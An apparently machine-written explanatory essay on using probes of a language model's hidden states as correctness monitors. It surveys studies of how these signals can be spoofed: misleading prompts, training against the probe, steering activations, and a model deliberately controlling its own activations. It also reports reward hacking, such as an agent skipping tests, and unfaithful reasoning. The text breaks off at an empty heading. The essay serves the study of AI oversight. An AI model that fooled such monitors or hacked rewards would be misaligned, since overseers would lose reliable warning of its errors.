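# Can a Language Model's Internal Self-Verification Signals Serve as Monitors If They Can Be Spoofed?

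## What an internal verification signal is, and what it means to spoof one

A latent self-verification signal is information inside a language model that predicts whether the model's own answer is right. It is in the numbers the model computes while producing text, so someone who reads only the text can't see it. Researchers can extract it with a small classifier, and a monitor could use the classifier's output to raise an alarm when something looks wrong, provided the signal measures what the monitor's builders think it does. Spoofing here means any process, deliberate or not, that makes the signal read "verified" when the property it is supposed to indicate is absent.

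Suppose a model receives the prompt "327 + 471 =" and writes 698 instead of 798. Before the model writes any digit of the answer, a classifier reads its internal state at the equals sign and puts the chance of a right answer at 0.94. A monitor set to raise an alarm below 0.5 would miss the error. The 0.94 is invented, but *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) did give a small model three-digit additions like this one and read its internal state at the equals sign. The paper scored only the hundreds digit, where most of the model's errors fell.

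### Hidden states, chains of thought and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors are called hidden states, or activations. Sun and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, so a researcher can inspect 26 vectors for a single token, such as the equals sign.

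A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, such as "7 + 1 is 8, 2 + 7 is 9, 3 + 4 is 7, so 798". Developers train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains, which often contain several intermediate answers. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits these chains into chunks with one intermediate answer each, and uses the last layer's hidden state at each chunk's last token as the input to a classifier.

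The classifier is a probe. To build one for correctness, researchers collect many of a model's answers, mark each as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0) against an answer key, save the hidden state h from a fixed position, and fit one weight for every number in it. The simplest kind, logistic regression, computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w · h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products. The function σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2.75 gives the 0.94 of the example, and −2.75 gives 0.06. Fitting means adjusting w and b to minimize the average log loss, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). A wrong answer with p = 0.94 has a loss of 2.81, while one with p = 0.06 has a loss of only 0.06. Zhang and colleagues allow the probe a small layer of its own between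 h and σ. They also reweight the loss, because a strong model's intermediate answers are mostly right and a probe that marked every answer correct would otherwise score well.

The labels determine what the probe predicts, but not which property of the hidden state it relies on. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they could answer a given question. They noted that such a predictor might learn how hard the question is in general and nothing about what this particular model knows. Training on different labels also produces a different signal. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained their probes to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree with one another. Those labels measure consistency,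 which does not guarantee correctness because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### How to score a probe

A useful probe should rank right answers above wrong ones and assign probabilities that match how often answers are right, though it can do either without the other.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

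Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If they match, about 80% of the answers that score about 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues compute it by sorting predictions into ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, finding the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of right answers, and averaging the gaps.

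Good calibration can hide a useless signal. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a probe that outputs 0.7 every time has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues make the same point with a forecaster who always predicts the historical average, and for this reason they prefer a measure that separates the two qualities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), and it splits into three parts:

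Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures calibration error, so smaller is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy within each group of answers given the same prediction is from overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. If 70% of answers are right, a constant prediction of 0.7 has reliability 0 and resolution 0, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

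A monitor also needs a threshold, which determines its catch rate (the share of bad cases it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of good cases it flags). Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are bad, and a monitor flags 15 of them along with 49 of the 980 good ones. Its catch rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is only 5%, but 49 of its 64 alarms are false. When bad cases are rare, people can waste a lot of attention on false alarms even if the monitor has a respectable AUROC.

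### What the monitor is supposed to catch

Wrong sums are the easy part. The hope is that the same signal might expose reward hacking and unfaithful reasoning.

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It arises in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a coding agent that was supposed to make a set of software tests pass but instead wrote a function that skipped every test.

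Unfaithful reasoning is written reasoning that does not reflect what produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the standard method of carrying the 1. In another test, Anthropic put hints about the answer into a question and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned them. The company compares this to passing a student a note before an exam. The student is unfaithful if they copy the answer from the note and write up different working.

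Both problems can occur even when the answer is correct. The sum 95 is correct, and an agent that skips the tests may well satisfy the program that grades it. A signal about correctness can therefore help only if it tracks the right kind of correctness.

### Four things that go by the name of self-verification

The most visible verification signal is the written check. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences of reasoning chains by function and gives "Wait, hold on, is that correct?" as its example of self-checking. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) gives annotators a stricter definition, under which "Let me double-check the arithmetic here" counts as verification but "Let me think again" does not, because it never refers to correctness. These sentences are ordinary output, so a model can write them without recomputing anything.

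Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a decision to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Under that scoring, a model with probability p of being right expects 3p − 2 points from answering, so answering has a higher expected score than passing only when p is above two thirds. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this sort of report "linguistic confidence". In its classification tasks, it takes "internal confidence" from the scores the model assigns to possible outputs, not from a probe, so "internal" does not always mean probe-based in this literature.

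Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. They had a model propose an answer, then showed it the question and the proposed answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gave to option A. It is more precise than a "yes", since it can be 0.55 or 0.95, but it is still the model's response to a question about its answer.

A probe reads the model's hidden states, so its reading is available even if the model is never asked about its own reliability and writes nothing about it. It is the only one of these signals that is latent. It is also harder to obtain, because it requires access to the model's activations and a set of labelled answers. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured stated confidence, P(True), a probe's reading and the likelihood of the answer's own tokens on the same conversations. Measuring them separately matters because evidence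 about one is not automatically evidence about another.

Any of these signals could track objective correctness, which is whether the answer is right by an outside standard, or self-judgement, which is whether the model says its answer is right when asked. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) illustrates a conflict between the two with a model that answers 197 to "What is 14 × 14?" (it is 196). When asked whether it believes the answer, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. Objective correctness is therefore 0 and self-judgement is 1, and a probe could be tracking either.

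### Four ways to spoof the signal

The simplest way for the signal to be wrong is honest error, in which the model represents a wrong answer as correct and the signal reflects that. The 197 is an example, and it involves no deception. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) constructed a different kind of case, a short solution that reads "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." A check that only compares the two 16s will find that they match and miss the arithmetic error. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables both a part and its check.

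The input can also move the signal. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told a model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the reverse of the truth. A probe for factual statements, fitted without that instruction, could then classify the false answers as factual, because the model's hidden states had changed while the probe's weights had not. More ordinary inputs might also move the signal, such as a user suggesting their own answer, which is what Tran varied. The model need not intend any of this. A person may write the input to fool the monitor, but a user who is only playing a game can have the same effect.

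Training can change the signal. If developers reward a model for a high probe score, training favours any change that raises the score, whether or not the model gives more right answers. Even training for an unrelated purpose can shift the hidden states until the old probe weights no longer fit them. OpenAI studied a similar problem in written reasoning, where developers can lower a model's reward whenever a monitor objects to its chain of thought. Spoofing that arises in training also requires no intent, because the training procedure adjusts the weights toward a higher score whether or not the model represents the monitor.

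In the last of the four ways, the only one that requires intent, the model changes the signal on purpose. "On purpose" can mean just that the model represents the reading it is to produce and its computation shifts to produce it, which doesn't imply consciousness. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this at all. They adapted neurofeedback, a method from brain research in which a person watches a measure of their own neural activity and tries to shift it. They showed models sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations, then asked the models to produce activations that matched a given label. A model that does this on request is following an instruction. To spoof a monitor deliberately, it would also need a goal that the monitor obstructs and enough information about what the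 monitor reads.

The right remedy depends on these differences. Better answer keys won't help if a model is steering its own activations, and searching for hidden motives won't help if the model is simply unable to multiply 14 by 14.

### Three views of such a monitor

Those who think the signal is usable argue that hidden states contain information about correctness that is missing from the model's text, and that a probe can extract it with little compute. Zhang and colleagues take this view, and use their probe as a verifier to decide when a model may stop reasoning.

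Critics argue that internal verification signals share the model's blind spots and become unreliable under training pressure. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the second objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

Engineers who build self-checking hardware hold a third view: a check should be trusted only against faults that its designers named in advance, and only as far as someone has measured its coverage. Coverage is the probability that the check detects a fault, given that the fault has occurred.

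The three camps disagree about whether the signal tracks objective correctness or the model's own judgement of its answer. If it tracks correctness, another question is whether it can help detect reward hacking or unfaithful reasoning, where the answer may be right. The camps also disagree about whether the signal still works after being used in training, and about how often an answer and its check fail together. They differ, too, on what test results they would require before anyone relied on the monitor, and against which kinds of spoofing.

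## The case for using hidden states as a monitor

A reasoning model has to decide when to stop, and whether to continue with an approach or write "wait" and try another. It produces each token in a forward pass, which is a single run through its layers, so whatever leads it to stop or start again must be present in the hidden states before the word appears. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) argues that even when a model writes out its reasoning, signals inside the forward pass have to drive the decision to backtrack.

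Training rewards right answers, so a model that stops when its answer is right and rechecks it when it is wrong will score better than one that stops at random. Training should therefore favour hidden states that differ between right and wrong answers, and a small probe can read hidden states. The monitor ignores what the model writes about itself, so it doesn't need that account to be honest or even competent.

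The argument has a gap, because a model needs some signal to stop, but that signal need not be about correctness. The model could learn to stop once it has reached the same answer twice, or once the chain is about as long as usual. Experiments are needed to determine whether hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Right and wrong answers in long chains of thought

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, using six open models. Five are R1-Distill models, which are Llama and Qwen models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) fine-tuned on reasoning text from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The sixth, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), AIME (a harder American contest) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles).

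To get labelled examples, the researchers split each chain of thought into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check" appeared. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer each chunk had reached and compared it with the correct one. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into a neighbouring chunk that had one. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 1,000 GSM8K problems gave 7,379 labelled chunks. They tried probes with and without a small hidden layer and, among the ten most accurate, kept the one with the fewest parameters. The chosen probe was plain logistic regression in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

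The probes reached an AUROC above 0.7 in every case except the 8B Llama model on logic puzzles, which scored 0.67. The best result, above 0.9, came from the 32B Qwen model on AIME, but that test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems. Zhang and colleagues report a calibration error below 0.1, but the values in their table range from 0.01 to 0.14, with three above 0.1, two of them on AIME.

A monitor also has to turn the score into an alarm, and the results for that step are less consistent. On GSM8K, the QwQ-32B probe passed 99% of right answers at its standard threshold, but the published scores imply that it caught only a few percent of wrong ones. Its accuracy was 83% mostly because QwQ-32B seldom gets these problems wrong.

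Hidden states contain some information about whether an answer will be right before the model gives it. For the 8B Llama model on MATH, a probe read the hidden states at the end of each paragraph within a chunk and predicted whether the upcoming answer would be right. Its accuracy peaked at 79% by the end of the chunk. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way in, 10 points lower at the midpoint and 5 points lower just before the end. Accuracy overstates the probe's ability here, since about 77% of this model's answers to the training problems were right. The AUROC of 0.84 at the end of the chunk is better evidence that the probe detects information about correctness.

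Zhang and colleagues then used the same model's probe to stop its reasoning early, taking the first intermediate answer that scored above a threshold as final. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on MATH fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens with no change in accuracy. At a similar length, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe. The reduction in tokens suggests the model has information about correctness that it doesn't fully use when deciding whether to stop. That helps anyone who wants to read this information from the hidden states, but it weakens the idea that the information is there because the model needs it to decide when to stop.

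The signal was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the 8B model that wasn't trained in long reasoning. Its probe had a lower AUROC and a higher calibration error, even when the researchers made the comparison fairer by testing the reasoning model only on final answers. They suggest that training on long chains strengthens self-verification. Alternatively, a long chain may just contain more evidence for the last hidden state to summarize, such as several attempts that agree.

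Zhang and colleagues also report that a probe can do much worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. For the 8B Llama model, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.82 on new GSM8K problems and 0.80 on MATH, but 0.69 on AIME and 0.56 on the logic puzzles, which is close to guessing. The puzzles themselves account for part of the drop, since even a probe trained on them scored only 0.67. Scores can also drop sharply between two sets of math problems. In QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH fell to 0.55 on GSM8K.

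The 8B model's probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers well (0.81), but its probabilities were off by 0.31 on average. A deployed model gets all kinds of problems, so an alarm threshold chosen on one kind may be wrong for another.

### Clue: two averages and a distance

A trained probe might owe its success to some accident of its training data, and a method with nothing to fit is a useful check on that. Clue, which comes mainly from Tencent AI Lab, computes two averages and measures a distance. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, recorded the hidden states of every layer at the marker that opens the model's reasoning and again at the marker that closes it, then subtracted:

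Δh = h_end − h_start.

The subtraction is meant to remove what the question contributed and keep what the reasoning changed. The researchers averaged Δh over 10,000 right solutions to get one reference point, V_right, and over 10,000 wrong solutions to get another, V_wrong. For a new solution, Clue measures the distance to each reference point layer by layer and takes the mean over the L layers:

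d(Δh, V) = (1/L) · Σ ‖Δh_l − V_l‖.

Clue classifies a solution as right if d is smaller for V_right than for V_wrong. Suppose a model has two layers, and a solution lies 3 units from V_right in the first layer and 5 in the second, but 4 and 8 units from V_wrong. The mean distance is 4 to V_right and 6 to V_wrong, so Clue classifies the solution as right.

The reference solutions came from older AIME problems and from MATH, and the test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The baseline was GPT-4o, which judged each solution from its final part without the reasoning, because it did worse when it also saw the reasoning. The table gives the share of wrong solutions each method caught and the share of correct solutions it wrongly flagged.

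| Model and test | Clue: catch rate | Clue: false alarms | GPT-4o: catch rate | GPT-4o: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 87.4% | 27.1% | 59.7% | 42.8% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 86.4% | 17.1% | 58.3% | 39.2% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 51.3% | 10.5% | 63.1% | 15.7% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 70.1% | 19.3% | 34.4% | 14.9% |

For the weaker model, Nemotron, Clue is clearly better than the GPT-4o judge on both measures. For Polaris, Clue missed almost half the wrong solutions on AIME 2024. Its overall accuracy there was 81.1%, only slightly above the 79.2% it would have scored by approving every solution. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a judge built on a current model would be harder to beat.

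Clue can also rank solutions by their distance from V_right. Nemotron generated 64 solutions to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and the most common answer was right 56.7% of the time. Taking the most common answer from only the 16 solutions nearest to V_right raised this to 70.0%, a gain of four problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method raised Polaris's accuracy from 56.6% to 59.6%. But Clue's top-ranked solution was right only 52.5% of the time on those questions, less often than a solution picked at random (55.2%).

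Other studies have found probes less useful for choosing among answers. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to choose among twelve attempts by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probe's choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe on two newer reasoning models was much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, but it nearly tied with voting at choosing answers. These results don't rule out using a probe as a monitor, which has to flag bad answers, not find the best one. They do suggest that the signal adds little when people have the compute to sample many answers and see whether they agree.

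Clue's success also depended on how the model was trained to reason. It worked well on models trained by reinforcement learning but poorly on two trained to imitate worked solutions, where its ranking barely matched a plain vote or did worse. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that imitation shows a model only good reasoning, while reinforcement learning also penalizes bad reasoning and so separates the two. Yet Zhang and colleagues' R1-Distill models were also trained by imitation, and trained probes worked well on them. The most likely explanation for both results is that both kinds of model contain the information, but it takes up a small part of the hidden state in models trained by imitation. A trained probe can give that part a large weight, whereas Clue weights every direction equally.

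Clue was right about 60% of the time on questions that went beyond mathematics and science to include law, finance and the humanities, even with reference points built from similar questions. The ACL conference version of the work, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li et al., 2026), limited the claim to tasks with a reliable way to tell success from failure. A developer who has such a check for every task has little need for Clue, so its value as a monitor depends on whether it works on tasks without one.

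### A verdict stored right after the answer

Probes and Clue show that someone outside the model can predict correctness from hidden states, but not that the model itself computes and stores an assessment of its answer, which the opening argument assumes. Kumaran and colleagues looked directly for such an assessment, mostly using Google's Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* tested whether a model works out its confidence before being asked for it. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. Because a token can draw only on the tokens before it, the hidden state at the line break can't depend on the request. If the model worked out its confidence only when asked, changing that hidden state should not affect the rating. But when the researchers pushed it along the direction that separates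 high-confidence from low-confidence answers, the stated confidence rose or fell substantially to match. The same push one token later had no effect. The researchers also transplanted the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and the stated confidence dropped even though the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged.

The stored assessment reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the token probabilities explained 10%. The researchers also found the assessment in the same place in Magistral Small, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer.

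Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, then asked whether this assessment is related to catching mistakes. The idea, which comes from research on human decisions, is that a model needs a second evaluation to notice an error, one that can disagree with the evaluation that produced the answer. If confidence were just the strength of the preference behind an answer, a model that always picks its most likely words could never doubt its choice. The paper compares this to the difference between recall and recognition, where a person may fail to recall a name and still know that the one they said is wrong.

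Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked it yes or no whether the answer was correct, and asked it to answer again, which raised accuracy to 79.2%. Gemma said yes to 98% of its right answers, but also to 68% of its wrong ones. A monitor that relied on asking the model would therefore have missed all of these approved errors, which made up about one in six of its original answers.

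A probe on the hidden state at the line break, before any request to check the answer, predicted the model's later verdict on that answer with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of other measures, which included stated confidence, token probabilities and whether the answer was right, reached 0.908. The gap was wider on wrong answers alone, where the probe scored 0.958 and the other measures 0.715. These scores are for predicting the model's self-judgement, not objective correctness.

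The hidden state also contained information that the model's visible behaviour didn't. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, about a third of the replacements were right. Stated confidence and the strength of the verdict together did not predict which ones (AUROC 0.475), while the probe did so modestly (0.614). The gap was larger in a smaller Qwen model, where the probe scored 0.774 and the behavioural signals scored 0.568.

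To test cause and effect, the researchers scrambled the answer's tokens so that Gemma could no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Removing that hidden state in an otherwise normal run did not reduce the ability, because the last token of the answer carried the same information. A monitor could use either place, but the model may not be relying on the one a probe reads.

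### What hidden states add to the text

A model computes its output from its hidden states, so the output can't contain more information about correctness than they do. But the hidden states are themselves computed from the prompt and the text so far, so anyone with those and a copy of the model could reproduce them exactly. In that strict sense, hidden states add no information to the prompt and text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) defines the question of whether hidden states carry more than the text in terms of usable information, meaning how much a reader with limited computing power can extract. The advantage of hidden states then depends on how capable the text's reader is.

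A probe that reads a model's hidden states can predict errors much better than a simple classifier that reads only the text. Yuan and colleagues stopped a small Qwen model after the first step of its solutions to mathematics problems. A probe predicted whether the whole solution would be correct with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that looked only at which words appeared. The model's stated confidence was hardly more useful than the word classifier, averaging 4.87 out of 5 on correct solutions and 4.55 on incorrect ones. The test had only 89 problems, and the 95% interval for the probe's AUROC was 0.63 to 0.84.

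A monitor that reads only text can match a hidden-state probe if it is trained for the task. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a probe on hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning on logic questions to predict whether each attempt would be right, using only attempts that hadn't yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. Question difficulty may explain part of this difference, so Kirin also compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a language model fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, which means that much of the information was also available in the text.

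Villuri and colleagues found a case where hidden states seem much more informative than the model's answers. They gave a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 conclusions, half of which followed from their premises, and asked whether each one did. It answered yes every time. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, even for argument structures it hadn't seen in training. But the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" before it picked a word also carried much of this information. "Yes" always scored higher, but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid, and the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.89. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. In ordinary question answering, where the model writes its own answer, ten visible features of the answer matched or outperformed the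 probes.

These results weaken the broad claim that hidden states contain information that the text doesn't reveal, but not the practical argument that monitoring them takes little compute. A strong text monitor is a second language model that has to read everything the first one writes. A linear probe on Gemma 3 27B needs only 5,376 weights and a constant, and it uses hidden states the model has already computed. *HSRM* (2026) describes a more elaborate verifier that reads the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step and has only 2 million parameters. Both are small enough for a developer to run on every response.

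*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the comparison closest to a real monitor, with much larger models and a strong reader. The researchers cut off chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at various points. A probe predicted which of four options the model would finally choose, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text and judged whether the model had settled on an option yet. This measures commitment to an answer, not correctness. Ordinary linear probes failed to predict the final choice, so the researchers used one that pools information from all the tokens so far.

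On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe could predict the final choice from near the start, while the text still read like deliberation. On GPQA, the probe and the text monitor improved together as the reasoning went on. The researchers scored the mismatch by how differently the two accuracies rose along the chain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. GPT-OSS showed a similar mismatch on MMLU and a smaller one, 0.227, on GPQA. Interrupting the chain and forcing an answer also showed much the same early commitment, though it took some extra computation.

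Boppana and colleagues take this as a reason to monitor activations alongside text. Monitoring text assumes that a model writes to be understood, which the training of reasoning models does not guarantee. Their probe results also give some reason to trust parts of the text. The model backtracked or announced a sudden realization almost only in responses where the probe's reading shifted sharply, so a written "wait" usually went with real uncertainty about the answer.

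## The case against trusting a model's own check

Critics can accept every result in favour of probes and still refuse to rely on them. Their argument has four steps:

1. The model under suspicion produces the signal. The same weights compute the answer and the hidden states that the probe reads.
2. The verdict and the fact are separate quantities. A model can represent an answer as right when the answer is wrong.
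3. Anything that moves the verdict without moving the fact makes the monitor wrong, and nothing in the reading gives this away.
4. Training, or any other process that favours a good reading, will tend to find a way of moving the verdict alone if one exists.

The formula for a linear probe, w · h + b, illustrates the third step. Adding a vector δ to the hidden state h changes the probe's score by w · δ, whether or not the answer changes. Suppose right answers score near 2, wrong ones score near −2, and the monitor raises an alarm below 0. If δ adds 3 to every score, wrong answers score about 1 and pass. Right answers still score higher, at about 5, so the AUROC is unchanged, but the monitor catches almost no wrong answers.

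The formula can't show whether such a δ would leave the answer unchanged. Researchers have tested this by changing a model's internals and observing the effect on the verdict and the answer.

### Switching off the check in a small model

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number at most once. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in the right format, and the model settled into a rigid routine of trying a combination and then marking it as a success or a failure.

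Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tried five combinations. It marked the first four results (−10, 46, 34 and 74) "not 28". Then it wrote 40 × 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28 and marked that "this works". The first result was wrong, because 40 − 14 − 20 is 6, but the mark was still right, because neither 6 nor −10 is 28. In this puzzle, then, the mark indicates whether the result matches the target, and arithmetic errors can go undetected.

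Because the format was fixed, the researchers knew exactly where each verdict would appear. They trained linear probes on the hidden states just before the model wrote "this" or "not", and the probes' accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produce the verdict. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the model needs the target number from the prompt to check its answer. When the model reached a right answer, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number. The researchers turned these heads off in 300 puzzles that the model had previously solved and approved. The model then rejected its correct answers almost every time and kept searching. Turning off just three heads, all in the same layer, had the same effect. The researchers chose those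 three based on how strongly they activate later parts of the network that promote words such as "success".

Lee and colleagues could also make the model accept a wrong answer. In a few illustrative runs, they added the probe's direction to the hidden states, and the model wrote "Yes, we got it!" after reaching 52 when the target was 46, although its sums had not changed.

The verdict can therefore be wrong in either direction while the arithmetic stays the same. When the three heads were turned off, the late layers' predictions after a right answer resembled those after a wrong one, so a probe on those layers would probably have flagged a correct sum as wrong.

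A similar gap can exist without anyone intervening. The four small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied check a sum mainly in their middle layers but compute it in higher ones. Because the check happens before the model has fully computed the result, it relies on attention heads that compare the numbers already in the text. Adding activations from the higher layers to the lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors.

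### Moving confidence in larger models

Lee and colleagues' model does only one task, so the separation might be a product of narrow training. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found something similar in three general reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. Wherever a model proposed an answer in its chain of thought, they added a sentence asking for its confidence from 0 to 9. They then took the difference between the average hidden states of 100 high-confidence cases and 100 low-confidence cases. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden states raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the direction lowered it.

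The same direction also affected how soon the models stopped reasoning. When the researchers added it from a mid-chain answer onward, the rest of the chain was 1,323 tokens shorter on average and repeated the answer about four fewer times. Subtracting it made the rest of the chain 2,511 tokens longer. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. On one contest problem, the unaltered model proposed the correct answer, 107, and immediately began to doubt it, while the altered model gave the same answer and stopped.

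Accuracy held up because the models rarely changed their answers when they rechecked them. They stated an answer six to ten times per chain on average, but 84% to 89% of the chains contained only one distinct answer, so doing more or less rechecking couldn't affect accuracy much. The experiment shows that confidence can change without accuracy changing, but mostly in cases where the answer was unlikely to change anyway.

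*VERS* (2026) reports a similar result for added doubt. A moderate push raised the number of paragraphs expressing doubt from 28.7 to 53.2 per run, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. A stronger push broke the model, and 55% of its outputs ran to the length limit.

Confidence does have some effect on problem-solving, however. When Cheng and colleagues raised it slightly from the first token, the accuracy of one model, Olmo 3, on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, or about one or two problems out of 30. Most of the loss disappeared when they waited 5,000 tokens before intervening. They suggest that early overconfidence stops the model from backtracking when it should. A model whose signal always read "verified" might therefore solve fewer hard problems.

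Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for confidence and accuracy in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fitted one probe to how often a model answered a question correctly and another to the confidence it stated when asked only for a rating. The cosine similarity between the two probes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of a Qwen model. Pushing along a confidence direction raised a Llama model's average stated confidence on competition mathematics from 18% to 86%. The model was only rating itself in these runs, so they did not test its ability to solve the problems. When models had to solve a problem and rate themselves in the same response, raising their confidence reduced their accuracy.

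This result partly supports using probes. If a monitor reads the accuracy direction, a push along a perpendicular confidence direction barely changes its reading, because w · δ is close to zero. Miao and Ungar use this by reading the accuracy direction and adjusting the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold. Their method corrects poorly calibrated stated confidence, but it would not help if something shifted the accuracy reading itself.

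### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed a different verdict, a model's judgement of whether it had meant to say something. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and was asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had intended that word. Normally the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's hidden states at the earlier sentence, the model said it had meant the word and made up a reason for having thought of it.

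Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting the matching concept in the right layers made the model disown the word less often. Planting it after the forced word did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier hidden states as a record of what it was going to say. This is a real internal check, and better than guessing from the text, but the planted concept falsified its result. Kumaran and colleagues found the same weakness in Gemma when they transplanted its stored confidence from one question to another.

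A model that detected such tampering could at least report it. Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected any. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

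### Do models inspect themselves at all?

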